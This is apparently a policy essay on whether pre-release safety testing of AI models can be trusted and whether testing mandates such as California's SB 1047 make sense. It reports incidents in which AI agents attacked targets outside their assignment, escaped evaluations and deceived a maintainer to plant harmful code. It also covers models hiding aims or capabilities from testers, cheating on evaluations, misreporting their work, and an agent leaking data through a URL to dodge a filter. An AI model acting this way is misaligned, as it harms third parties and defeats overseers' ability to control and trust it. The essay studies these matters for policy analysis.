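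Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that a language model's safe behaviour in a test is no reason to expect safe behaviour elsewhere. Engineers trust a car that does well in a crash test because they know that its frame is built to absorb the impact and will do the same on a public road. Nobody has comparable knowledge of why a language model gave a safe answer. Arvan compares this to parents who can infer little about how a teenager will behave at college from the teenager's sobriety at home. A capable model with harmful aims would also have a motive to hide them until after its release. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), he goes further and calls alignment a fool's errand.

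Arvan is right that a test result needs some reason to carry over to new conditions, but that reason need not be knowledge of the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, because it had helped so many patients in ordinary life. Evaluators can likewise make tests more like real use, which limits how far a model's behaviour can differ between the two, as Santos-Grueiro's bound implies. OpenAI says that when it improved a model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in production. This is the company's own account, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that tests provide no information.

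Realism is difficult to achieve and may not last. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks with Astra, another AI model imitated the tools that Astra called. A judge model compared Astra's version of a task with the original and took Astra's for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57 per cent among tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, so stated awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might. Infobae reports that OpenAI also warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

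Looking inside the model answers Arvan more directly, since it could supply the missing explanation of why the model behaved well. Researchers can already suppress the internal signals associated with tests and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does not, the test result becomes more credible. However, the signals measure awareness of being tested imperfectly, and strong interventions can damage the model's general performance. Outside evaluators usually cannot try this on a closed model.

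Arvan's argument is weakest against tests of what a model can do, because a model cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks. It may hide a skill, but if it breaks into the copied network in 34 of 100 runs, it has that skill whether or not it recognised the test, and later failures would not change that. The tester must still make sure that the model solved the task instead of exploiting a fault in the scoring, which METR found difficult with GPT-5.6 Sol.

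Failures are harder to interpret when a test measures what a model chooses to do. Britain's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment in simulated security exercises, often while considering that the setting might be fake. The institute could not yet tell how much that suspicion influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged that the targets were simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

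## What pre-release testing has caught, missed and caused

In 2026, developers changed releases several times because of tests that fell short of proof, so such tests can be useful. But some of that year's most serious incidents happened before a release or during a test, so the timing of tests matters as well as their results.

### Releases that changed

| Model | Who found the problem | What happened |
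|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic, in internal tests | Anthropic gave access only to selected partners |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, in internal tests and expert assessments | OpenAI delayed parts of the release and restricted the advanced cyber features |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, in internal tests | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Researchers at Amazon, an outside company | The US government imposed export controls three days after release, and Anthropic suspended the model |

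Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "strikingly capable" at finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not releasing commercially. It shared the model with the Project Glasswing consortium, whose members used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. In June Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for Glasswing partners. The company was therefore still selling such capabilities, but it had changed who could use them and on what terms.

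OpenAI took longer to decide on Astra. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, this level covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. Astra then scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known flaws. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently published flaws, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra met the "critical" threshold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges against real software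 and hardware, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI released Astra two days later but reserved its most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Safety may not have been the only motive, since OpenAI was courting customers for defensive cybersecurity and saw these sales as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026). The company had also just dealt with a serious security breach, described below, after which it paused some training for two weeks. The tests were one reason for the restrictions, but outsiders cannot tell how much difference the tests alone made.

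OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain commercially, because the company was competing with Anthropic for business customers. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reports that internal tests had raised concerns about safety and alignment. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

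Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to its system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model's results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, so they do not show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the version that OpenAI cancelled. They also do not show how bad a result has to be before OpenAI cancels a release.

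Tests are best at finding problems, and in all three cases the developer found one. The developer also ran the decisive tests and decided how to respond. Critics of mandates add that no outside evaluation has ever blocked a model's release, but these cases refute the broader claim that testing changes nothing.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no quick way to check nationality. The suspension did not result from a pre-release test. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to the company statement quoted in Willison (2026).

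According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the reason was that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, but the safeguards could still be bypassed this way.

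Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because several less capable models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension was largely a false alarm that kept people from using Fable 5 for almost three weeks, while the help it was meant to block remained available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers could check it by running the same requests on the other models.

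The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

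Developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, which was part of the difficulty. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Without a scale like this, people could still disagree about whether the result of a mandatory test of a model's safeguards justified stopping a release.

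### What government testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the model's cyber filters off. In a simulated exercise, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives rates of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The targets were outside the exercise. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

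OpenAI's own test had ranked the two newer models in the opposite order from AISI's. The company gave them very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried such an attack in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did. An official who saw only one of the two results would have thought Astra either the safer or the more dangerous model, depending on which result it was.

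Both results can be correct because the tasks differed. OpenAI had based its test on a real breach and focused Astra's training on respecting security restrictions. A good result on such a test shows that the model no longer makes a known mistake in a familiar setting. AISI also found past incidents useful for designing tests, but concluded that evaluators need to find failures that no earlier model has shown. It called this an urgent, unsolved problem.

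AISI's figure also depends on how the exercise was designed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of those attacks. Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

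AISI published these findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Help Net Security does not report any change to the release as a result. A later AISI test had its clearest effect outside the AI companies. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

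The result does not mean that these models can break into any company, because the simulated network had no human defenders and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. A set-up mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The public did not learn the result until two weeks after the model went on sale.

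CAISI had earlier shown that government testing could improve security without stopping a product. It received early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a person's behalf, and later tested the released version. That later testing found two new flaws that a skilled attacker could have used to take control of the agent's session. When the flaws were combined with another attack, the attempt succeeded about 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this work as collaboration that improved security. Because these flaws were found after release, testing was still needed then, even though CAISI had early access.

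### Danger before release and during tests

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* questioned whether release was the right moment to focus on. Testing before sale makes sense for products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer still keeps it private. Someone might steal it, an employee might secretly misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

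METR therefore recommended that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also called for better security, monitoring of internal use and more disclosure. METR still wanted developers to test before release, which it called "likely a necessary measure", though not sufficient to ensure safety.

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's system card. Anthropic announced the model in April. A government review in the 30 days before the announcement would have started after employees were already using the model, too late to prevent any harm from that earlier use, though the timing does not show that any occurred.

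In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that looks for dangerous capabilities, told his staff to remember the break-in as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

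OpenAI says later tests indicate that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the agents were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been if customers had used them. Evaluators often switch safeguards off, as in the break-in test, so they may be handling a more dangerous version of a model than the public receives.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its own cybersecurity evaluations. A configuration mistake had left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes the incidents at both companies as happening during standard pre-deployment safety testing.

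AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

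Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that AISI did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 per cent), and one was among the 35 it did with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left material online that later agents found and used.

Several of the causes came from the design of the exercise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several that they were not, but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. But some agents went beyond the exercise even when they had everything they needed to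 solve it as intended. AISI could not establish when the agents had identified their targets as real.

These incidents only partly support METR's argument. The agents took harmful action without being told to, but they seem to have been using forbidden means to pursue their assigned tasks, so the incidents are weak evidence that models have hidden aims. They also provide no evidence about theft or misuse by employees. Mythos 5 had been available to partners since June, so AISI's incident shows that tests can be dangerous but provides little evidence on whether they should take place before release.

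METR wanted earlier testing, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, made a similar case after the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that a smart model with bad aims "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". However, running the same tests earlier would not have prevented the breaches, because the tests themselves created the opportunity for them. A mandate that requires more testing but not secure test environments could therefore add to the danger.

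Developers and evaluators have begun to change their methods. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that models like Astra must now go through an alignment evaluation that can block their internal use. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models again and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. It also reports that both companies had said it would make sense to pace development.

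### The conditions testers work under

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, describes outside evaluators with too little time and access. Some said they now had days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, so they soon reach the developer's limit on requests.

In the Zero Energy results, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve the network, at a cost of $429. An evaluator with three days, running one attempt at a time, would complete one run and part of another. If a weaker model's failed attempts took as long, 100 of them would take almost six months and still leave open a success rate of up to 3 per cent. They would cost about $43,000 in computing, so limited time and access are a bigger obstacle to a test like this than the cost of running the model.

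Limits on access can also make a model look less capable than it is. AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power changed their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. When a model fails a task under a tight limit, the failure may be due more to the limit than to the model's ability.

Designing good tests costs money too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test that would use serious, unpublished flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. New tests can also quickly become too easy. AISI had planned to use the Zero Energy test for several months, according to TRT Haber, but the models beat it as soon as AISI ran it.

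Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says many of these problems arise because developers grant access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A mandate could give evaluators a right to more time and better access, but it would not by itself provide the staff or the tests.

### Gaps in the public record

AISI discovered its incident because a security system flagged unusual data leaving its network. It then began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. Other organisations may have had incidents that set off no alarm, and they have little incentive to publicise near misses. Asking models what they did is not a reliable substitute for monitoring. In July, AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, and that models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.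 GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

The public record of release decisions is also incomplete. It leaves out cases where a developer quietly repaired a model after a bad result, which would support testing, or quietly ignored the result, which would count against it. Counting the known cases therefore cannot show how often tests change decisions.

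Even when a decision is public, nobody can observe what would have happened without the test. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, criminals might have used it to attack companies, or defenders might have fixed their systems sooner. Comparing heavily tested models with lightly tested ones would not settle whether testing prevents incidents, because developers and governments have most reason to test the models they think most dangerous. Those models could be involved in more incidents even if the tests prevented many others.

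## The case against testing mandates

Opponents of testing mandates use the unverifiability argument in two ways. Some say that a mandate requires a guarantee of safety, which no developer can give. Others say that a mandate makes models look safe without showing that they are. Lawmakers can answer the first objection by requiring less than proof, but this lets dangerous models pass more often, which strengthens the second objection.

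### SB 1047 and the demand for a guarantee

The complaint about guarantees came up repeatedly in the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and later versions also required a training cost above $100 million.

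The March version, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), asked each developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required the developer to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety, allow for later changes to the model, including fine-tuning (further training on new data) by outside experts, and certify the determination under penalty of perjury.

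A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but it had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, and test the model after training. It could not start training, or later release the model, if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The determination therefore exempted developers from these duties. An April text from the California Legislature (2024) renamed it a "limited duty exemption", a more accurate name, but still required developers to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability.

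Opponents focused on this exemption. The Chamber of Progress (2024), a trade group, called the determination "effectively impossible" because developers would have to make it before anyone could know what the model could do. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said the exemption would make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models, called the requirement "nearly impossible to meet" in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, because others could add almost anything to a model by fine-tuning it. All three make the plain claim without mentioning Rice's theorem.

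The bill's critics were largely right about the exemption. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and a developer that wanted to rule out a hazardous capability would have had to predict what the best outside experts could later get out of its model. But it does not follow that the bill as a whole demanded a guarantee. If hardly any developer could qualify for the exemption, nearly all would have had to carry out the full set of duties, which is an objection to the cost of complying.

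In June an Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill that would require a developer to write a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The protocol would also name tests sufficient to give that assurance. The committee called the requirements "not onerous" and said they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

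Opponents continued to object that California's AI safety bill required proof of safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Caltech researchers wrote in a letter that the bill required a level of confidence that was "virtually impossible". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said that the bill would harm developers by making them "predict every possible use of their model". Brookings agrees that nobody could be that confident, but replies that the bill did not require it. When the Caltech letter came out, the bill already stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

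That clause answers the charge of impossibility, but opponents could fairly have objected that it did not specify how much uncertainty a developer could leave. A company with 10,000 clean tests could not have told from the wording alone whether they were enough.

In August the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. A driver who takes reasonable care may still hit someone, and a court judges how she drove without requiring her to have ruled out an accident. Under the amended bill, a court would likewise have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan and whether the developer had followed it. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a close reading of the amended text, thezvi wrote, "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". The same amendments removed the penalty of perjury and moved some of the required tests from before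 training to before deployment.

| Version | Standard | If the developer fell short | Did it demand a guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and April 2024 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | It took on further duties, and could proceed unless an unreasonable risk remained | Almost, but only for the exemption |
| June 2024 | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk | No; the text rejected that reading |
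| August 2024 | Reasonable care | It faced civil penalties only if harm occurred or was imminent | No |

Brookings thinks the misreading probably helped push "reasonable assurance" out of the bill, and expects the change would have reduced rigour and increased legal certainty. If so, opponents weakened the bill partly by attacking a requirement it no longer contained.

Some opponents also continued to misread the bill after it was amended. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024), which speaks for California businesses, described the bill as requiring a "positive safety determination", months after the legislature had dropped the term. A letter that NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups sent to Governor Gavin Newsom later that month reflected the new wording, but it said that developers would have to provide "reasonable care" that their models would not create harm, which presents a duty to act carefully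 as a promise about the outcome.

The same letter quoted eight Californian members of Congress, who had written that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including their privacy. This concern has little to do with whether anyone can verify a model. A developer that could prove how its model responds to every input would still have to monitor its customers to find out what they did with the answers. After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's underlying design.

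A comment under an *Open Letter* asking for a veto comes closer to Rice's theorem than any other document in the dispute. Danielle Fong, who runs an energy company, wrote that AI is "computationally complete", so nobody can simulate in advance everything it might do, but she did not name the theorem. Another signatory, Rohan Tandon, opposed the bill, arguing that nobody was anywhere near building a Turing-complete AI. Reasonable care does not require a developer to simulate everything an AI might do, whichever of them was right about the technology.

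Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made a better objection to the final version in the same place. Companies would have to guess what a court would later find reasonable, and the safest choice would be to copy everyone else. Developers with a new and better safety method would avoid using it for fear of being sued. This could happen even if every test were perfect. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by letting officials recognise new methods in their guidance, provided the officials did so promptly.

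Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it would not have covered smaller, specialised models, which might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not argue that developers cannot prove safety, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Opponents of mandates can cite the veto in favour of rules about particular uses of AI, but it does not support the claim that SB 1047 required the impossible.

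### Waiting for better evidence

Newsom also insisted that any California rule rest on "empirical evidence and science", and the NetChoice letter called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical". Members of Congress had argued that the science of testing was not ready. These arguments are related to the demand for proof, but they place the burden on lawmakers, who must show that models are dangerous before requiring developers to test them.

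Gandhi replied in *Setting the Record Straight* on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill. He wrote that society should not wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it, and that the bill required only reasonable care in testing for and preventing critical harm, which many leading companies had already promised the White House. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued more generally in 2025 that too high a bar for evidence favours inaction. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, added that procedural duties help produce the missing evidence.

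Much of what anyone knows about a new model's dangerous capabilities comes from testing it. If a government will act only on evidence but lets companies decide whether to collect and publish that evidence, it may wait a long time for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the models are.

Acting early has risks too. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities jump suddenly. This tradeoff gives lawmakers more reason to require tests and publication, which are fairly cheap and produce evidence, than to let an agency block a release on weak evidence.

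If companies already do most of this testing, as the bill's supporters said, then requiring it burdens them little but also adds little safety at first. The gain comes later, when a company under commercial pressure wants to skip a test or keep quiet about a bad result.

Supporters of SB 1047 stressed how little it demanded. In August 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio et al., 2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". According to the letter, the bill had no licensing, required no permission from an agency, and relied on companies' own assessments of risk. These features address the complaint about guarantees, but a critic worried about false reassurance would object to them.

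### Tests that reassure without assuring

Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science now at the Hoover Institution, makes this complaint from the deregulatory side. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) writes that requiring safety tests as a condition of release is "unlikely to be effective". He gives three reasons in a single sentence, without a formal proof: the risks are broad, people can use models in many ways, and the technology changes fast.

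Most of Koonin's paper is about whether anyone can check what developers around the world are doing. Nuclear weapons require large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. Biological weapons need less, but companies that synthesise DNA can at least screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin says that training a dangerous AI model leaves no such trace, because from outside it looks like any other large computing job. Strict rules in one country would then hold back that country's companies but not their rivals abroad.

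This argument is about verifying compliance, and it would apply equally if testers could prove that a model was safe. It is also weaker against testing mandates than against treaties, because a state can make tests a condition of selling in its market, wherever the developer is based. Gandhi made this point about SB 1047, which would have covered any company doing business in California. Koonin is right that such a rule does not reach a foreign developer that offers its model as a free download. His remark that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to build a dangerous system applies poorly to rules for models that cost $100 million to train, though the cost of a given capability falls over time.

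Koonin objects to a pass-or-fail decision at the moment of release, but he does not think tests are worthless. He would require American developers to record their safety evaluations and their testers' findings, and to open those records to a government body. He sees merit in supervision like that of bank examiners, who can demand repairs before a problem becomes a public crisis. The records would help an examiner only if tests revealed something about danger. He also hopes research into the inner workings of models will make them easier to oversee, so he does not regard verification as impossible in principle.

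Whether passing a test makes people careless is an empirical question, and Koonin offers no measurement of the effect. In the earlier invented example, a test lowered the share of dangerous models among those released from 10 to 4.5 per cent. If the harm a dangerous model does grows in proportion to its use, people would have to use models that had passed more than 2.2 times as much as untested ones before the expected harm from each released model exceeded its old level. If dangerous models recognised the test and behaved well, so that the share fell only to 9.5 per cent, an increase in use of a little over 5 per cent would be enough. False reassurance is therefore a serious worry only if the test is weak, but a regulator often cannot tell whether it is.

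Koonin warns that even the documentation he favours could become "compliance theater". Critics usually use the term for a rule that a company can satisfy without making anybody safer. A mandate fits this description if the company runs the test, files the report and releases the model whatever the result. Publishing the results can prevent this even where the law sets no pass mark, because customers, journalists and other agencies may act on what they read, as Britain's cyber security agency did after AISI's results on Astra.

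### From Rice's theorem to rules for AI agents

In *The Two Boundaries* (2026), Alan McCann of the company Mashin uses "theater" in a narrower sense, and he does rely on Rice's theorem. He compares what an AI agent can do with what its rules cover. He treats a capability that no rule covers as a risk. He calls a rule theater if it covers something the agent cannot do, because such a rule prevents nothing and may distract people from the real gaps.

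In his example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent fetches sensitive data from the database, writes it into a web address and opens that address in the browser, which sends the data out of the company by a route the filter does not monitor. The filter searches email subject lines for credit card numbers, which the agent cannot access.

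McCann's argument from the theorem has three steps:

1. Whether a program's actions comply with a policy is a non-trivial property of its behaviour.
2. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program.
3. Filters, safety training and monitoring can therefore only approximate compliance, and a system has both risk and theater unless its designer can prove that its rules cover exactly what it can do.

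The first two steps are sound if the agent may run arbitrary programs. The third goes too far, because a designer who cannot prove that there is no gap has not shown that there is one. McCann also says that no content filter can determine in general whether a given output breaks a rule about meaning. Rice's theorem does not imply this, because a filter judges a finished piece of text and does not have to predict what a program will do. McCann's later argument, that nobody can specify exactly what counts as harmful text, is better and does not depend on Rice's theorem.

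*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), another preprint, similarly argues from the theorem to a general gap between what overseers promise and what they can prove. One of its examples of a property that no analysis can always decide is that an agent "stays within its refund limit", which is correct for arbitrary programs. But a shop can enforce the limit without analysing the agent, by having the payment system add up the agent's refunds and refuse any that would exceed the limit.

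In McCann's own solution, the agent's code may only compute. To act, the agent must submit a request in a fixed format. A single gate checks whether the agent has permission for that kind of action, then carries it out or refuses. The gate examines a short request instead of a program, so the theorem does not rule out this check. This resembles denying an agent permission to send the customer database anywhere.

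The difficulty returns when permission depends on what a request means. In McCann's example the agent is allowed to browse, so a request to open a web address would pass a simple permission check even if the address contained stolen data. The gate could restrict the agent to approved addresses, but this would also block harmless pages. It could instead check addresses for hidden data, but that requires the sort of judgement that filters get wrong. McCann accepts that his design would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one.

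He also calculates how gaps add up. If a monitor covers 99 per cent of the routes by which an agent can act, he writes, the chance that at least one of 100 actions escapes it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and for 1,000 actions it is 99.996 per cent. The calculation assumes that the actions are independent and that each has a 1 per cent chance of taking an unwatched route. It also counts every unwatched action, harmful or not. If one unwatched action in 10,000 did damage, the chance of damage in 1,000 actions would be about 0.1 per cent. That may still be too high for a bank that runs a million such tasks, but it is a long way from near-certainty.

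McCann reports that a computer has checked 454 theorems about his design. According to the companion paper, *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), the result that depends on Rice's theorem has been proved only by hand. Checking that proof by computer would not settle the dispute over mandates, because the dispute depends on how the theorem applies to policy.

McCann does not draw the futility conclusion himself. He leaves institutions and politics outside his paper, and he writes that several layers of imperfect safeguards can make a system safe enough for many uses. Anyone using his argument against testing mandates would have to add that a rule that leaves some risk is not worth having. The argument could equally support a different mandate, requiring developers of agents to build a gate like his, which officials would then have to inspect.

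His definition of theater also doesn't carry over to tests. A filter for credit card numbers is pointless when the designer knows that the agent has no such numbers. But nobody yet knows whether the model has the dangerous capability being tested for, so the test is useful even if it finds that the model seems to lack it.

### Critics who want stronger tests

Some people who call official testing inadequate want more of it. In May 2026, after the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a review of new models before release, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that company executives would help design the review. She also argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She writes that nearly 80 per cent of the world's computing power for AI is privately owned and nearly 70 per cent of new PhDs in the field go straight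 into industry, so the companies employ most of the people who could check their work.

Hatheway's argument does not depend on either version of unverifiability. Reviewers who are afraid of the company could misreport even a mathematical proof, and making them fully independent would not let them prove that a model is safe. She wants a network of institutes at universities and non-profit organisations, with their own computers and secure funding, to test models before and after release and publish the results. She objects to a particular kind of official review, and a testing mandate could be designed to address her objection.

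The same concern applies to the standards body that Hassabis proposed, because AI companies would fund it. In the proposal's final stage, models would have to pass the body's tests, which would add the consequences that Hatheway found missing. But a body that depends on the companies' money has a reason to write tests that their models can pass. The government could collect the money as a fixed levy, so that no company could threaten to withhold it. Even if the reviewers were independent of the companies, officials could control them for political ends. Reports that CAISI staff answer informally to a White House office make this danger more plausible.

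Safety researchers have a different complaint, about the limits of what even an independent and well-funded tester can learn. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a test might still succeed with better tools or further training.

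On a set of tests called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the flaws of one common type. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. An official who had set a limit of 50 per cent would have approved the model based on the earlier result, although the model itself was the same in both tests.

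Barnett and Thiergart call the limits of testing fundamental "within the current paradigm", by which they mean judging a model from its observed behaviour. They do not cite Rice's theorem. The example supports them, but it also shows that more skilled testers can establish a much higher lower bound on a model's capabilities. Failing to find a capability is weak evidence of its absence after a quick attempt, but considerably stronger evidence after months of work by people with better tools than any attacker has. Barnett and Thiergart write that a failure "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that a capability is missing. A failure could therefore still be weaker evidence, and it could count for more when combined with evidence of how hard the testers tried.

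The unverifiability argument treats misuse by people separately from harm that a model causes on its own. To assess misuse, testers need only be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. They may have access to a version without safety training, or be able to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if someone steals the model or its developer publishes it for download, and no private evaluator can be sure of outdoing a hostile state. To assess a model with aims of its own, testers must find abilities that the model might hide and might use better than any human could. Fine-tuning can bring out a hidden skill if testers have examples to train on, but they have none for attacks that no human has thought of.

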